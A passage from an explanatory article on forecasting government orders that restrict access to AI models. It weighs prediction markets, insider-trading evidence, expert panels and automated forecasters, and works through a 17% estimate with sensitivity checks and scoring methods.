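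- **California's SB 1047.** This bill would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety plans and accept liability for some disasters. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
- **Federal pre-emption of state AI laws.** In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the provision out.

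A forecaster who knew nothing about these disputes could have given every dramatic outcome a 10% chance. That forecaster would have an average Brier score of (8 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 9 = 0.10 on the nine TikTok deadlines and a score of 0.01 on each of the other three questions. Traders' prices add information only if they score better than this at a fixed time before the deadline, such as 30 days. The last price before settlement almost always scores close to zero because everyone knows the answer by then, as with Polymarket's 99% on 1 July, after Anthropic had reopened Fable 5. There is no known scorecard with fixed dates for these four disputes, so they are better evidence of how rarely dramatic outcomes happen than of whether traders can predict them.

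The two cases also differ in who decided. Whether the Senate would keep the pre-emption clause depended on 100 people, each with staff, donors and home-state officials who knew something about their views. Markets are good at gathering scattered information of that kind. One governor decided the fate of SB 1047, and a handful of officials can issue an order against an AI model, because an is-informed letter requires no vote or formal review by other departments. If only those officials know what they are about to do, the public has little information for a market to gather.

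### Why prices drift from probabilities

Markets make some errors often enough that a forecaster can correct for them.

Prediction market traders overpay for long shots. Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in *Makers and Takers* (2025). Prices became more accurate as settlement approached, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that loss rate, a contract priced at 8 cents wins about 3% of the time. The error shrinks as prices rise, so it matters much more for a long shot like "Will the government ban Gemini this month?" than for a question priced at 17%.

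Some of those errors persist because traders' money is tied up until a contract settles. Suppose a contract on an order within 390 days costs 5 cents and the true chance is 2%. A trader who knows this can buy the opposite side for 95 cents and expect to receive 98, a gain of about 3% over more than a year. A savings account may pay as much without the risk, so traders have little reason to push the price down to 2 cents. Kalshi has reduced the problem by paying interest on open positions, but fees and risk remain. This can't explain the 44%, because a trader who thought the true chance was 8% could have bought the opposite side for 56 cents and expected to receive 92, a gain of 64% in six months.

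Thin trading explains it better. Only about $6,100 was available to trade against on that contract, so even a trader certain of the answer could have earned no more than a few thousand dollars, and few professionals would research export-control law for that. On 16 June the contract on lifting the directive stood at 49%, according to CryptoSlate. After 29 hours and $12,200 of trading, it stood at 29.5%, though no announcement explains the fall.

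Most of the money on these exchanges goes elsewhere. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's when Astral Codex Ten looked. Among the Fable 5 contracts, people preferred quick results. They traded $60,900 on whether access would return by 17 June, within five days of the ban (Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 17?* (2026) records that it settled no). By 24 June they had traded only $228 on 17 July, the contract most useful to a business choosing a replacement, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?*

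A 2025 study by Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of about $2.4 billion of bets on the 2024 US election found that 93% of markets on PredictIt beat chance, against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, even though PredictIt was by far the smallest of the three and limited how much each person could bet. Their measure is crude, and elections attract partisans in a way that export licences don't, but the result is a reason not to treat trading volume as a measure of accuracy.

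### Traders who already know

Some prices are accurate because somebody has inside information. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit that investigates illicit finance, looked for insider trading on Polymarket. It defined a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 staked within one hour on an outcome that the market gave at most a 35% chance. Sen (2026, *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny*) reports that the group flagged 556 suspicious accounts, and that 152 accounts made about $8 million on US military markets, an average of about $53,000 each.

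On military questions, bets placed at odds of about one in three or lower won more than half the time, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Profiting from War*. On the day of the June 2025 strikes on Iran, one user bet almost $4,000 on an American attack, placing the last bet an hour before the strikes began, and won over $20,000. In a later case, an account called "Magamyman" bet $87,000 on strikes against Iran at odds of 17%, 71 minutes before the news broke, and collected more than $553,000 (Quartz's *A Polymarket bet placed shortly before news of U.S. strikes on Iran*).

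These patterns don't prove that officials or soldiers were trading. Some winners will have been lucky, and accounts are flagged as suspicious partly because they won. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes fast traders who exploit the delay between an event and the market's closing, and software that looks for signs of insiders and tells its users to copy them. A sudden price rise may therefore start with one informed trader, or with uninformed ones, and then grow as users of this software copy the trades.

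If large bets placed at an implied probability of one in three win half the time, seeing one doubles a forecaster's odds for the event, from 0.5 to 1. This likelihood ratio of 2 is the same as for a credible report that officials are drafting an order, and it would raise the 17% estimate to 29%. The ratio comes from military markets, though, and nobody has measured it for AI rules.

Many officials and company staff knew about Amazon's report before Lutnick sent his letter, and could have traded on it if a contract had existed. Contracts on further orders now exist, so a jump in price might give warning of the next one, though probably only hours ahead.

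### Political experts and forecasting panels

The best-known test of expert political forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. Most questions asked whether something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The experts did little better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

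The findings of Tetlock's study fit this problem well, although none of its participants were forecasting bans on AI models. On 11 June, most observers thought an order against a deployed model was close to impossible, because the United States had never issued one. After June, it was easy to build a sweeping theory that the government had seized control of AI releases, and anyone who held it would have expected several more orders by now.

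Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 his Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project identified the most accurate 2% of its volunteers as *superforecasters*, and they stayed accurate in later years. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) used the same tournament to compare markets with *prediction polls*, in which people state probabilities directly and receive scores instead of money. Across 261 questions and more than 2,400 participants, the markets were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. The polls were more accurate once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then moved the average further from 50%. Their advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions. The model question runs for 390 days, so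 a well-run poll might be a better guide to it than a market.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, works much like a poll. Anyone can submit a probability, and the site publishes a combined figure that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters don't tie up any money, which removes one distortion, but they also lose no money by leaving an old forecast in place.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped found, runs panels of superforecasters and subject experts. Its 2022 tournament on long-term risks to humanity included some questions on AI progress that have since resolved. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. An AI did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI on other measures. This matters for regulation because officials reacted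 in June to what a model could do. A forecaster who relies on a panel that underestimates AI progress will also expect dangerous abilities, and government alarm about them, later than they arrive.

None of these groups is known to have asked, before 12 June, whether a government would order restrictions on a model already on sale, so there are no known forecasts to score. Their general findings about forecasting are still useful, mainly as advice on combining opinions and avoiding forecasts of 0% or 100%.

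### Automated forecasts

FutureSearch, which uses AI to produce forecasts, gave a 40% chance in June that Americans would regain Fable 5 without Anthropic first fully meeting the White House's demands. One promising route was for Anthropic to reopen the model to Americans alone, since Lutnick's letter covered only foreigners and the company's new privacy policy, due around 8 July, would let it collect identity documents. But Anthropic had a stock market listing ahead and strong reasons not to defy the President, and its own foreign staff would still have needed licences to work on the model. FutureSearch thought a negotiated package or a stalemate that could run into 2027 was more likely.

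Access returned through a negotiated package, with no identity checks. There is no known record of how the question was resolved, and its wording supports either answer. The new filter targeted one technique and did not make Fable 5 nearly unbreakable, which suggests a yes. But Americans regained access only after the government and Anthropic had agreed on terms, which counts as a no under the question's terms. A no fits the reasoning in the forecast better, because there the path to a yes was Anthropic acting alone. The 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 if the answer is no and 0.36 if it is yes.

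The forecast's analysis was better than its probability. It correctly identified both sides' incentives and Anthropic's preference for a deal. However, it gave too much weight to a long stalemate, whereas Polymarket's traders on 24 June gave a 96% chance of a return by the end of the year. It also combined several outcomes into one probability. Separate forecasts of the date, the terms and the role of identity checks would have been easier to score and more useful to a customer.

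Octagon AI compared its own model's forecasts with Kalshi's prices. It gave Fable 5 an 8.8% chance of returning before 27 June, partly because officials had announced no timeline, while traders gave 20%. Fable 5 did not return by then, so Octagon had the better Brier score, 0.008 against 0.04. For a return before 24 July, it agreed with the traders. The one extra success doesn't show much skill, because past orders already suggested that a quick reversal was unlikely. An earlier Octagon page had also repeated the false report that Fable 5 was back on 18 June.

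Automated commentary can also make a market price look better supported than it is. CryptoSlate's page on the directive carried an AI-written analysis of why traders were almost evenly split, with "disruption" on one side and "inertia" on the other, but the price shown beside it had already fallen from 48.5% to 29.5%. The explanation would have sounded equally convincing at either price, so it doesn't help a forecaster choose between them.

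### How much weight each source deserves

The simplest way to combine sources is to convert their probabilities to the same question and period, then take a weighted average. The weights below are judgements for the model question, and the remaining weight goes to the estimate from past orders and present conditions.

| Source | Share of the forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current market price, over $100,000 traded, small gap between buying and selling prices | 40% | Informed traders have something to gain |
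| Current market price, a few thousand dollars traded | 10% | One person can set the price |
| Market price more than a month old | 0% | Later news and the passing of time have overtaken it |
| Combined forecast of 50 or more active people on a platform | 40% | Good record on long questions |
| One automated forecast | 5% | Short record, and errors from bad news reports |
| One lawyer's or official's prediction | 5% | Poor record, unless the official is the one deciding |
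| Expert panel on AI progress | 0% | Doesn't ask about orders, though it can inform the adjustment for capability |

If a small market priced the model question at 40% today, the forecast would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 40% = 19%. If $100,000 had been traded at the same price, the forecast would be 0.6 × 17% + 0.4 × 40% = 26%. The Polymarket price of 44% is five months old and concerns a different period, so it gets no weight and the estimate stays at 17%.

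Markets deserve more weight once an order has been issued. Traders opened contracts on Fable 5's return within a day, and their forecasts scored slightly better than the record of past orders, so a forecast of how long a new restriction will last can reasonably give markets half the weight. For a date with only $40 or $200 staked on it, a forecaster should instead estimate from the more heavily traded contracts for dates on either side.

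## A complete forecast, worked from start to finish

As of 5 December 2026, a reasonable estimate is about a 17% chance that a US federal agency will issue a binding order before 1 January 2028 that limits who may use a named AI model already on general sale. The estimate combines four past records with four judgements about present conditions.

### The starting rates

The direct record is one order in the 4.0 years since ChatGPT came out. The rate formula gave a 30% chance from this record, but it adds half an event so that an empty record doesn't give zero. None of the four records used here is empty, so the half event is unnecessary. With one event in *T* years, the chance of another in the next *t* years is then *t* / (*T* + *t*), and the odds are *t* / *T*. For the direct record, the odds are 1.07 / 4.0 = 0.27, which is a 21% chance.

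| Record | Events and years | Odds | Log-odds | Weight | Reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US orders against AI models | 1 in 4.0 | 0.268 | −1.32 | 50% | The event itself, under current officials |
| Chip-design letters of 2025 | 1 in 8.3 | 0.129 | −2.05 | 25% | Same legal tool and American products, but only China lost access |
| TikTok and WeChat orders | 1 in 11.9 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 12.5% | Consumer apps, but foreign ones, under other powers |
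| Kaspersky ban | 1 in 5.7 | 0.188 | −1.67 | 12.5% | A named product, but Russian, after a three-year inquiry |

The weights are judgements in the same proportions as earlier, when the older records counted for a half, a quarter and a quarter as much as the direct one.

### Averaging the log-odds

*Log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and unlikely events have negative ones. The combined forecast is the weighted average

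*L* = *w*₁ℓ₁ + *w*₂ℓ₂ + *w*₃ℓ₃ + *w*₄ℓ₄

where each ℓ is a record's log-odds and each *w* its weight. Here

*L* = 0.5 × (−1.32) + 0.25 × (−2.05) + 0.125 × (−2.41) + 0.125 × (−1.67) = −1.68

Turning this back into odds gives e^(−1.68) = 0.186, so the probability is 0.186 / 1.186 = 15.7%. The earlier estimate, which added up weighted events and years, was 15%.

Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, which is the reason for averaging them. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the average is what a forecaster would believe after seeing evidence of the average strength. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that other rules suit other situations. A plain average of the probabilities is right when only one of several descriptions applies and nobody knows which, and that is arguably the case here. The plain average gives 16.4%, so the choice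 of rule hardly matters.

Multiplying the odds is right when forecasters start from the same even odds and then see independent evidence. The four records don't meet those conditions, and multiplying their odds would give an absurdly low 0.06%.

Some forecasters also push a combined probability further from 50%, because people who each hold only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. This forecast leaves it out because three of the four records describe the same department.

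### Present conditions, one at a time

The 15.7% probability has to be split between American and foreign models, because conditions have changed differently for each. It is easier to split the expected number of orders, −ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.171. Based on the weights, three-quarters of that goes to American models and a quarter to foreign ones.

| Step | Multiplier | Expected orders, American models | Expected orders, foreign models | Chance of at least one |
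|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | | 0.128 | 0.043 | 15.7% |
| Officials worry more often about American models | × 1.5 | 0.192 | 0.043 | 20.9% |
| More of those worries arise before release | × 0.73 | 0.141 | 0.043 | 16.8% |
| Opponents of a ban on Chinese models have left | × 1.25 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 17.7% |
| Officials look for milder measures | × 0.8 | 0.141 | 0.043 | 16.8% |

The first three multipliers repeat the earlier judgements about present conditions, and the last reflects newer reporting. In November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to say on its website that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim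 was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Officials about to ban a Chinese model would have less need for such a plan, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support, so the multiplier is only a little below 1.

The five months without an order since June need no step of their own, because they are already part of the 4.0 years.

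### Comparison with outside forecasts

No live market price on the model question has come to light. The closest outside forecast comes from FutureSearch, which estimated the chance that another leading developer would receive an order comparable to Anthropic's. It gave 12% by the end of 2026, 20% by mid-2027 and 30% by the end of 2027. If 2026 ends without an order, those figures imply a chance for 2027 of

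(0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 20%

FutureSearch reasoned that other laboratories cooperate with the government and officials had signalled no plans to extend the controls, but that each new model gives researchers more safeguards to break. Its question excludes a second order against Anthropic, so its figure for the model question would be somewhat higher than 20%. A single automated forecast warrants a 5% weight, which moves the estimate from 16.8% to 17.0%.

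Prices from June are too old to use, but they show what wording does. In the middle of that month, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 52% chance to a new binding restriction on another American model by the end of the year. Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* counted general rules, laws and limits on a single country. A narrower question about OpenAI and xAI stood at 40%, although Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* also counted models still in testing. The chance that OpenAI would limit a model to the United States stood at 24% in Manifold's *Will any OpenAI models be restricted to US in 2026?*

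The forecast is therefore 17%. The underlying rate is uncertain because the weighted records come to only two events in 12.6 years. After the same adjustments, a 90% range for the probability is 3% to 35%. Anyone deciding whether to place a bet or buy a backup should still use 17%.

### Which choice moves the answer most

Each row changes one choice and keeps the rest.

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
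| None | 17% |
| **Window** | |
| The first six months only | 8% |
| To the end of 2028 | 30% |
| **Weights and method** | |
| Log-odds pushed 1.5 times further from zero | 8% |
| Only the three older records | 12% |
| Equal weights | 14% |
| Only the direct record | 22% |
| Half an event added to every record | 24% |
| Direct record starts with Mythos in April 2026 | 26% |
| **Wording** | |
| Americans must lose access too | 11% |
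| Bans on the government's own use count | 69% |
| Requests and limits before release count | About 85% |

The Mythos row leaves out the step for more frequent worries because the April start is already based on the assumption that stronger models changed how officials behave. The row about Americans is based on the assumption that half of developers would respond to a ban on foreigners by shutting out everyone.

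The wording of the question changes the answer far more than the choice of method does. The 69% is based on at least five federal bans in four years on the government's own use of a named developer's AI. Two were the measures against Anthropic in February 2026. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) describes the other three: a Commerce Department ban on DeepSeek on government devices, a Navy instruction to its members, and this year's order from the Department of Homeland Security. The latest order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek. It exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions, according to Bot Mutiny.

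The 85% is a judgement, based on limits at the government's request becoming routine by the summer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites a CNBC report that officials were choosing which companies could use the latest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases, so even the answer to that question could be disputed.

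### The European Commission

The rate formula fails for the European Commission. It has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models for only about four months, and it has not restricted a model. With no events in 0.34 years, the formula gives

1 − (0.34 / 1.41)^0.5 = 51%

Nearly all of that comes from the invented half event. It is better to multiply the steps that the Commission would have to complete before 2028:

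1. It opens a formal investigation of at least one developer, 85%. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open two.
2. It reaches a decision against the developer in time, 20%. Its case against X under another law took almost two years to end in a fine.
3. It tells the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and doesn't settle for better safeguards, 10%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1.7%. An emergency, such as a serious attack traced to a model on sale, might let the Commission skip most of these steps. That possibility adds perhaps 1 percentage point, for a total of about 3%. The third step's probability is the hardest to judge, and raising it to 30% would make the total 6%.

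This forecast covers only the Commission. A forecast for orders by any authority in the EU would also have to include Italy's privacy regulator, whose three orders alone gave a probability of 56%.

### A US order against a Chinese open-weight model

Nearly all the foreign models that worry officials are Chinese, and their developers let anyone download them. The 4% for foreign models is therefore close to the answer already, but it can be checked with a different input, the trade truce with China:

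| | Chance of this | Chance of an order if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truce holds through 2027 | 75% | 2% | 1.5% |
| The truce collapses | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| **Total** | | | **4%** |

These are also judgements, but a forecaster can use them to decide what to watch. The first date to watch is 10 January 2027, when the United States is due to end its suspension of the rule on companies half-owned by blacklisted firms.

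Open weights weaken the case for an order. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce once people can download a model. That affects this forecast only if it discourages officials from signing an order.

On 15 July a Polymarket contract on a ban of any open-source model in 2026 stood at 17%, or about 35% over the model question's window. People had traded only $262 on it, and buyers and sellers were five cents apart. Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* (2026) also shows that the contract's rules differ from the model question's. The contract covers American open models and acts of Congress, but it doesn't count a ban that removes a model from a single channel. An order that only made Apple and Google drop the DeepSeek app might therefore settle the model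 question as yes and this contract as no.

### Several models at once

Suppose a business uses three American developers, each with a 5% chance of an order. If the orders were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%, and the chance that all three received one would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

But the same few officials decide all three cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Washington starts using such letters regularly. Each developer then has a 40% chance of receiving one, against 1.1% otherwise. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one order falls to 11%, and the chance that all three receive one rises to 0.64%, or about 1 in 156. In this example, multiplying the probabilities as if the cases were independent overstates the chance of at least one order and makes the chance that every backup fails together about 50 times too low.

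Even when nobody knows how closely two events are linked, the chance of at least one of them is never below the larger probability or above the sum of the two, as Tammet and colleagues explain. In July, Polymarket traders gave 31% to the removal of another Anthropic model and 22% to the removal of a Chinese one, so the chance of at least one removal was between 31% and 53%. The traders' 44% for any major developer looked too low if the two events were independent, but it falls within these limits. In the present forecast, the chance of an order against an American model is 13.1% and against a foreign one 4.2%, so the total must be between 13.1% and 17.3%. This range is narrow because the chance of an order against a foreign model is so small.

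### Five common errors

The easiest mistake to make after June is to treat one vivid case as a trend. An automated trader on Manifold put the chance of another action by the end of the year near 70%, partly because the bar had "already been cleared once this year". A forecaster is probably making this mistake if the argument for a high probability fails without the June letter, since a real trend would include other cases.

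When forecasters count the same warning twice, it is often because several news outlets reported it. In October, Farrell, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) all covered the same notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Reports that share a document, a date or the same unnamed officials should together change a forecast only once.

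When forecasters mistake a threat for an order, the report they read usually has a verb such as "weighs", "considers" or "floats" and no signature, date or named legal power. Talk of banning DeepSeek was common in early 2025, and 534 people traded $162,000 on whether a ban would cover most Americans by that June, according to Polymarket Explorer, but no such ban came.

A forecast about orders can be accurate without counting restrictions that governments only request, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to plan for losing access. A sign of this problem is one number used for both the chance of an order and the chance of losing access. In the earlier example with invented rates, a requested restriction was six times as likely as an order.

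Failing to update when nothing happens leaves an old number under a new date. Suppose no order has become public by 7 June 2027. The direct record is then one event in 4.5 years, and 0.57 years of the window remain. The rate formula with its half event, which gave 30% in December 2026, now gives

1 − (4.5 / 5.07)^1.5 = 16%

The full forecast also falls, from 17% to 9%. Each record is now half a year longer, so the odds become 0.57 / 4.5 = 0.127 for the direct record and 0.065, 0.046 and 0.092 for the other three. The weights and adjustments stay the same. Most of the fall comes from the shorter time left, which alone would give 9.3%. The lower rate takes off less than half a percentage point, because six months without an order is unsurprising when the rate is about one order in six years.

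A month with no known order may have had one that isn't public yet. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter four days after he sent it, according to Harvard Law Review, but the July order against DeepSeek stayed private for almost three months. A careful forecaster could count the latest three months as only half observed, which changes the 9% estimate by less than one percentage point.

### Scoring a forecast that resolves once

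If no order comes, a 17% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.17² = 0.03. If one comes, it gets 0.83² = 0.69. Neither score shows whether 17% was the right number. Suppose the true chance is 17%. On average, a forecast of 17% will score 0.141, a forecast of 5% will score 0.156, and a forecast of 30% will score 0.158. The two wrong forecasts score only about 0.015 worse on average, while the outcome changes the 17% forecast's score by 0.66.

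We can still compare two forecasters on a single result by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. If no order comes, the person who said 17% gave that outcome 83% and the person who said 30% gave it 70%, so the ratio is 1.19, which barely favours the first. It would take 14 unrelated questions with the same forecasts, all ending in no, to reach a ratio of 10. If an order comes, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.17 = 1.8 in favour of the second. Using all three of FutureSearch's dates would add little evidence, because one order or its absence would mostly decide the results on all three.

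Forecasters can learn more by recording their probability every month and averaging the Brier scores over the whole window. If no order comes, a forecast that stays at 17% averages 0.029, and one that falls steadily to zero averages about 0.010. This rewards updating, but it is still one test of whether the forecaster understood the risk.

Scoring the forecast's inputs gives more tests than scoring its final answer alone. The forecast assumes a 60% chance that officials become seriously worried about an American model, a 55% chance that the worry arises after release, and a 40% chance that they then respond with an order. News reports, hearings and delayed launches will give some evidence on the first two by 2028, even if no order comes. The 85% forecast for a European investigation and the 75% forecast for the truce will resolve too. A forecaster who writes these numbers down now, with a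 rule for settling each one, could have five or six scores by the time the main question closes. Several of the scores depend on the same officials, so they amount to fewer than five or six independent tests.
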